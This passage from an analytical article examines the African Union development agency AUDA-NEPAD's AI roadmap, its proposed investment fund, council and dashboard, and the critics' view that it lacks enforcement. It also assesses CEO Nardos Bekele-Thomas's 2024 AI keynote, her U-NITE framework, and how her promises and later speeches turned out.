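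This fits the agency's mandate to execute continental projects, but its role overlaps considerably with the Commission's. Both are supposed to raise money for AI. The strategy has an advisory board to help governments with AI policy, and the roadmap has an AI Governance Advisory Council for nearly the same purpose. The AU also plans a dashboard to show progress on AI, while the agency intends to build one itself with the Commission. The reporting lines are unclear too, because the roadmap has member states reporting to the "AU STYIP Secretariat" in one passage and the "AU AI Secretariat" in another, and the agency doesn't explain either.

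The $200 million AU AI Investment Fund is the most developed of the proposals, though its purpose differs between the chapter on the economic climate and the annex. In the chapter, it supports research, start-ups and industrial uses of AI. In the annex, it buys shares in AI companies and lends to them, while research money comes from a separate $100 million grant fund, the one in the white paper. The 2024 draft set the size of each investment at between $500,000 and $5 million, so $200 million would pay for between 40 and 400 investments over five years.

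The agency wants to place the investment fund inside the African Education, Science, Technology and Innovation Fund. It would seek money from national technology budgets, sovereign wealth funds, private investors and donors. The roadmap records no pledges from any of them.

The advisory council would recommend policy, give guidance on bias, transparency and safety, and oversee workforce training. The agency does not specify who would appoint the council's members or whether governments would have to respond to their advice. The dashboard would track investment, the spread of AI and each country's compliance with AU policies on ethics, privacy and cybersecurity. It would rely on governments to report their own progress, which the agency can encourage but not require.

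The table shows which of the main proposals have someone responsible, a sum of money and a date.

| Proposal | Owner | Money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fund | The agency | $200m target over five years | 2025–2027 |
| Grant fund | None named | $100m target over five years | None |
| Advisory council | None named | None | None |
| Dashboard | The agency, with the Commission and others | None | None |
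| National AI rules | Member states | None | 2025–2027 |
| Trials in farming, schools and health | None named | None | 2025–2027 |
| AI in public administration and digital identity | None named | None | From 2028 |
| Annual prize for solutions to African problems | None named | Prizes of $100,000 to $2m | No start date |

Only the investment fund has all three, and its budget is a target.

### Policy without enforcement

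Yilma and Wodajo write that the roadmap "merely provides high-level recommendations on governance", while the agency claims that it "translates high-level policy into actionable steps". The critics are right about governance. For example, the roadmap sets governments a 2027 deadline for launching sandboxes in health care, education, finance and farming, but does not suggest which countries might go first, which regulators would run them or how a trial should end. The agency has a better case on finance, where it at least offers amounts and a place to put the money.

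They also argue that the AU wrote the strategy chiefly to influence the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN members were then negotiating. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the Commission, told the Executive Council in Accra that the strategy and a companion text would "serve as advocacy instruments" in those talks. The UN adopted the compact in September 2024, two months after the strategy's endorsement.

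The speech is good evidence that the strategy was written in a hurry, but it doesn't prove that advocacy was the main aim. The strategy contains a timetable to 2030, a midterm review and pages of advice on teacher training and crop disease, which a negotiating paper wouldn't need. The Commission probably wanted both a position for the UN negotiations in New York and a programme for Africa, and the UN's calendar set the deadline.

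The more serious complaint is that the strategy sets out no path to law. It contains no plan for a continental treaty and does not make clear whether governments should pass AI legislation or simply write their own strategies. When Yilma and Wodajo wrote in 2025, close to a dozen African countries had AI strategies or policies, but the two researchers knew of proposed AI laws only in Morocco and Ethiopia. Morocco's bill would create a regulator. Ethiopia's would ban certain AI systems and criminalize violations. It closely follows the EU's approach, a kind of borrowing that Jake Effoduh, another researcher they discuss, calls "normative mimicry". Yilma and Wodajo expect more of it, because a vague continental policy leaves governments to look for models abroad.

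The AU has no way to legislate on AI comparable to the EU's, which can pass a regulation that applies directly in all its member states. The AU would need either a treaty, with the delays that the cybersecurity convention met, or separate laws in 55 countries. Its defenders could reply that Europe also began with a strategy, which the European Commission published in April 2018, and that the AI Act followed only in 2024, so it is too early to say the AU has failed.

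Africa's AI plans call for several advisory bodies. In 2025 the AU and nearly all its member states signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which backs an African AI Scientific Panel to study risks and opportunities. This panel would be in addition to the strategy's advisory board, ethics board and expert group, the roadmap's council and the agency's existing panel.

It is unclear whether the agency's fund, council and dashboard exist as of late 2026. The agency described all three as plans in February 2025, and later that year Yilma and Wodajo still described the strategy's two boards as proposals. The advisory board is due by the end of December 2026 under the AU's timetable.

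The agency's influence on national strategies is just as hard to establish. The AU counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. It did not credit the agency with helping to write any of them. All six governments had finished theirs by the end of 2023, before the agency unveiled its white paper.

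## What Bekele-Thomas says about AI

In August 2024, a month after the AU endorsed its AI strategy, Bekele-Thomas gave a keynote at a digital policy summit in Addis Ababa. She began the speech, *AI for Good in Africa* (Bekele-Thomas, 2024), by saying that nobody had used AI to write it. She argued that AI could speed up the continent's development, that patchy infrastructure and inconsistent policies stood in the way, and that governments therefore needed a common approach. The speech is the clearest record of her own views on AI, since neither the white paper nor the roadmap carries her name. The text is dated 21 August, but the Ethiopian News Agency's report of the speech, *AI Transformative Power in Addressing Africa's Multifaceted Challenges* (ENA, 2024), is dated 20 August, so she probably spoke on the 20th.

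### Her case for AI

She mainly compares AI to the mobile phone. Millions of Africans got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline, and she hopes AI will let the continent skip stages in the same way. The comparison overstates AI's ability to do this, because mobile phones replaced the landline network, whereas most AI services need an internet connection and reliable power, which many Africans do not have. Text-message services such as FarmDrive, the credit scheme in the panel's 2021 report, avoid part of this problem.

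By Bekele-Thomas's figures, Africa has 24% of the global disease burden but only 1% of government health spending. Rural patients often live far from a specialist, and AI could do some of the specialist's work. She mentioned William Wasswa, the panel member, who uses AI to detect cervical cancer in Uganda, and a Kenyan start-up whose "virtual clinic" application answers patients' questions. She said the application provides accurate diagnoses and treatments, but gave no accuracy figures. The error rate is especially important because the application advises patients directly, and there may be no doctor to catch a mistake.

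Bekele-Thomas said in the speech that farming employs about 60% of Africa's workers and produces nearly 35% of its GDP. South African farms use AI to monitor soil, forecast the weather, spot crop disease early and decide when to irrigate. She credited these systems with raising yields and using fewer resources, but again gave no numbers. In Kenya, communities and companies use AI to process environmental data before making decisions about land and climate risk.

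Her argument is weakest on schools. She said that 33 million African children were out of school and that AI could adapt lessons to each pupil. But her examples were an AI faculty at Kafr El Sheikh University in Egypt, a research centre spread across five South African universities, and graduate programmes in Rwanda that Google supports. These train people to build AI, and they don't show that AI can teach children to read, especially children who have no school to go to.

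Her better example was mapping. Humanitarian organisations had long lacked reliable maps of Africa and struggled to find the communities that needed help. With outside partners, they used AI to map more than 410 million buildings and 17 million kilometres of road. Bekele-Thomas said this would have taken thousands of years by hand. That is about right for one person working full-time, who would need roughly 3,400 years for the buildings alone at a minute each. The map is finished, and aid agencies can use it even if some villages are not online.

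She also said a growing number of governments were adopting AI, but conceded that they were still the exception. Tunisia uses it to detect fraud in public finance, and police in South Africa and Uganda use it to detect gunshots. She presented the police systems as public-sector reform and did not discuss safeguards, although the panel had earlier warned about police abuse.

### Obstacles, risks and U-NITE

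Bekele-Thomas described several obstacles in the speech. Just over 40% of Africans used the internet, with a wide gap between cities and the countryside. Mobile connections were unreliable, and many people lacked basic digital skills. Many countries had no AI policy, and those that did had not coordinated them. She warned that without a cohesive approach, Africa "risks falling behind in the global AI race". In ENA's version of the sentence, Africa already "is falling behind".

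She named three risks:

- **Bias.** A system that learns from skewed data can reinforce stereotypes or make decisions that hurt vulnerable groups.
- **Poor fit.** Africa has many languages and cultures, and a system that developers have not adapted to them can widen existing inequalities.
- **Weak data protection.** In many countries the laws on personal data are still underdeveloped.

Her answer to all this was a framework called U-NITE, which she described as a strategic roadmap for aligning AI and digital policy across the continent. Each letter stands for one part:

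| Letter | Part | What she said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| U | Unified policies | Remove barriers to cross-border work and to investment in digital infrastructure |
| N | National investments | Build the foundations AI needs, guided by a shared vision |
| I | Inclusive growth | Spread the benefits to everyone, especially marginalised communities |
| T | Technological empowerment | Give countries the tools and knowledge to lead in AI |
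| E | Economic advancement | Create jobs and make Africa a leader in the digital economy |

Only the first two are actions a government could take. The other three are mostly results she hopes for, and she does not explain in the speech how they would come about. A finance minister would want to know how much to invest and in what, and a regulator would want to know which laws to align first. U-NITE has no budget, deadline or lead body. The roadmap the agency published six months later does not use the name U-NITE.

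### What a common policy could fix

Harmonised rules would help most with selling across borders. Without them, the maker of a program that reads X-rays might have to seek approval in each country separately, which a small firm can hardly afford. According to The Diplomatic Society's *NEPAD at 25* (2026), a programme to harmonise medicine regulation, which the agency supports, cut the time to register a medicine in the East African Community from between two and three years to under twelve months. If regulators could do the same for medical AI, more companies might find it worth serving small countries.

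It is much harder to see how an AI policy would get people online. Besides her figure for internet access, Bekele-Thomas reported that broadband had reached more than 25% of Africans, well above a target of 10% for 2040, and that a continental infrastructure programme had helped connect 17 countries by fibre-optic cable. The target was evidently far too low, since the continent passed it some sixteen years early with most people still offline. The progress came from laying cables, and governments had to cooperate to lay them across borders. That supports her general case for unity, but common rules on AI had little to do with the progress.

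Cables are only part of the answer. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, the moderator of a session on African AI said that networks already covered most of the continent but usage remained very low, largely because people lacked the skills. A Meta executive on the same panel put more weight on the price of connections and devices. Both remarks come from the captions of IGF's *Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* (2025), which may contain transcription errors. Aligning AI policies between neighbouring countries does not help people who have a mobile signal but cannot afford a smartphone.

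An AU policy adviser at the session suggested starting with centres of excellence in cities, which already have connectivity, and expected difficulties in extending AI to remote areas. This may be the practical course, but it would first benefit the people who are already best served, whereas Bekele-Thomas wants AI to improve rural livelihoods.

Reducing bias and poor fit takes money as well as rules. A common policy could require developers to test their products on African data, but someone has to fund its collection. A representative of GIZ, Germany's development agency, told the IGF session about its work with Mozilla on open collections of recorded speech in languages that commercial AI covers badly, such as Swahili. On privacy, a shared law would still need national regulators able to enforce it, as the Worldcoin case in Kenya showed. If the common standard is weak, harmonisation can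 also let a biased product that passes it enter every market at once.

The strongest reply to these doubts is that Africa cannot wait for universal internet access before it writes rules for AI, since the products are arriving anyway. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) asks whether it makes sense to talk of sovereign AI ethics when 300 million citizens lack fibre connectivity, but also observes that the AU treats its lack of capacity as the reason to act. That is a good argument for having policies early, but it does not support the keynote's larger claim that a unified framework would turn a fragmented digital landscape into a "unified powerhouse".

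### What became of her promises

As Bekele-Thomas described it, the Continental Mechanism on AI Governance would be more like a library than a regulator. Officials could use it to find AI policies, legal instruments and examples of good practice from across Africa, on subjects from data privacy to ethics. It would be cheap compared with most of the agency's plans and useful to a ministry drafting its first AI law. AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa* does not mention it (the roadmap's dashboard is a different tool), and it is unclear whether the agency ever built the mechanism.

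**The Digital Readiness Index** would score countries on infrastructure, regulation, skills and capacity for innovation, so that governments could see where to invest. Bekele-Thomas said in August 2024 that the agency was developing it. In February 2025 the agency described an "AU AI Readiness Index" as still "to be developed", which appears to be the same idea under a new name. This version would measure infrastructure, governance, research output and the workforce, and build on UNESCO's existing method for assessing countries. The agency also wants to compare African states with the United States, China and the EU, which would mostly confirm that Africa is far behind. Comparing Malawi with Zambia, for example, might give either government something to act on. AUDA-NEPAD reports that it collected data on AI adoption through national audits and surveys, but the roadmap does not include the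 results.

Bekele-Thomas promised **a first continental conference on AI in health care** for June 2025, in partnership with Egypt, the consultancy Moharram & Partners, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) and African universities. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt to Host Africa's First AI Healthcare Conference at Africa Health ExCon* announced it as part of a medical trade fair in Cairo from 24 to 27 June. It is unclear whether the conference took place as planned.

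The more important promise was that the conference would produce guidelines for AI in health, with ways to oversee systems and compensate or otherwise help people they harm. There is no sign that these guidelines are finished. The roadmap includes continental guidelines for particular sectors in its work for 2025 to 2027. According to Healthy DEvelopments, a website of the German development ministry, Africa CDC head Jean Kaseya has described a broader AU framework for AI as still in development, with approval expected in 2026. Until such guidelines exist, the makers of Kenya's virtual clinic or an X-ray program have no continental standard to meet.

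The youth competition is the promise she most clearly kept. The agency started it with Ele-vate AI Africa, Tanzania's government and the Arab Bank for Economic Development in Africa, and it drew more than 1,000 applications. Tanzania hosted the first event in Dar es Salaam, and two Tanzanian projects were among the winners. Medicopress' *Tanzania Dominates Africa AI, Robotics Competition With 3D-Hand & PPR Solution* describes them as a 3D-printed prosthetic hand, Mkono-1, and an AI-assisted system for eliminating a disease of sheep and goats.

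The competition then became annual. Innovation Bridge, a South African innovation portal, advertised the 2025 edition, which the agency ran with South Africa's trade department. Egypt agreed to host the third edition, with applications open until 30 June 2026, according to the listings site Opportunities for Africans. At one edition, Geraldine Gloria Kyazze won the Presidential Award for MyMedikoz, a platform that keeps a patient's medical records together and flags possible health risks. PC Tech Magazine's *Geraldine Gloria Kyazze Wins Presidential Award* reports that the organisers want the competition to connect young inventors with investors and policymakers. The competition should be judged on whether it does this, and the agency could help show that at little cost by publishing how many winners have found funding or customers a year later.

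Bekele-Thomas also told the summit that the white paper existed only in early drafts and that the agency aimed to launch both it and the roadmap. The agency later launched the roadmap.

### Her speeches since 2024

She has said little about AI in her later speeches. Bekele-Thomas (2024) spoke to the World Policy Conference that December about the infrastructure AI depends on, including broadband, cybersecurity and "the data centers that we badly require", but did not mention AI. She spent longer on electricity. Africa had 237 gigawatts of generating capacity, she said, and needed 1,200 to carry out the current ten-year stage of Agenda 2063. She invited private investors to help build and run power plants and grids, which governments had previously been expected to pay for. Data centres would have to compete with factories and homes for that power.

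At a dinner for ambassadors in Pretoria in 2025, Bekele-Thomas promoted a proposed African Union Development Fund to help close an estimated $3 trillion gap in funding for Agenda 2063. Her agency described it as an investment fund and "not a grant facility". Molobi does not mention AI in an account of the evening, but reports that the agency had helped organise a discussion in April 2025 on strengthening Africa's influence in the G20.

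Barbara Glover, the programme officer on Bekele-Thomas's staff who helped present the white paper, was more specific about the cost of AI. She told the 2025 IGF session that open-source AI lets young Africans build tools without paying for closed systems they could not afford. She mentioned work with Meta on using its Llama models, which developers can download. The moderator objected that Llama is only superficially open, so public services built on it could become dependent on Meta. Meta's representative replied that openness is a matter of degree and that developers can retrain and adapt the models. The agency should take the objection seriously, given its own white paper's complaints about foreign technology companies. Bekele-Thomas may not share Glover's views.

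In April 2026, Bekele-Thomas spoke to African ambassadors in China, a week before China was due to remove tariffs on imports from 53 African countries. In *Keynote Address by H.E. Mrs. Nardos Bekele-Thomas, CEO AUDA-NEPAD*, Bekele-Thomas (2026) asked China to pay for early studies of industrial projects and to "facilitate access to critical technologies" that would make African firms more productive. She did not say which technologies, and she did not mention AI, data or computing power, although China is a major supplier of Africa's AI.

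The address is still useful for judging her case for U-NITE. She pointed out that about 70% of African exports to China already entered duty-free and another 22% faced tariffs below 5%, so tariffs could not be holding trade back. African firms needed finance, transport, testing laboratories and the capacity to produce at scale. "A door is not a factory," she told the ambassadors. Similarly, common AI rules may open 55 markets to an African start-up, but they will not supply it with electricity, data or customers who can get online.

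She still believed in unity. In Addis Ababa she had warned against fragmented AI policies, and in China she warned against "53 disconnected export pushes". But her emphasis had moved from agreeing on frameworks to carrying them out. In her speech for NEPAD's twenty-fifth anniversary in May, published by Jambo Africa Online (2026), she said that the distance between continental ambition and delivery "remains too wide". She complained of institutions that lack the authority, capacity or money to do what people expect of them. She listed "technological disruption", climate pressure and debt among the forces changing the world, without naming AI. By September, New African was quoting her as telling development partners that "we know what to do".

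In 2024, Bekele-Thomas wanted Africa to be "a leader in shaping" how AI serves humanity. Her later speeches add nothing about who should write the global rules for AI, but they don't show that she has lost interest in the technology. A trade meeting and an anniversary dinner are not obvious places to discuss it, and her agency published its roadmap and continued the youth competition in the meantime. AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap is more detailed than her 2024 remarks, and calls for African influence on AI rules at the UN, the G20 and the World Trade Organization.

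In these speeches and reported remarks, Bekele-Thomas does not discuss people losing control of advanced AI or AI causing a catastrophe. The dangers she described in 2024 were unfair decisions, misuse of personal data and being left behind. Her silence on the other risks does not show whether she agrees with the white paper, which dismissed the more extreme fears as myths.
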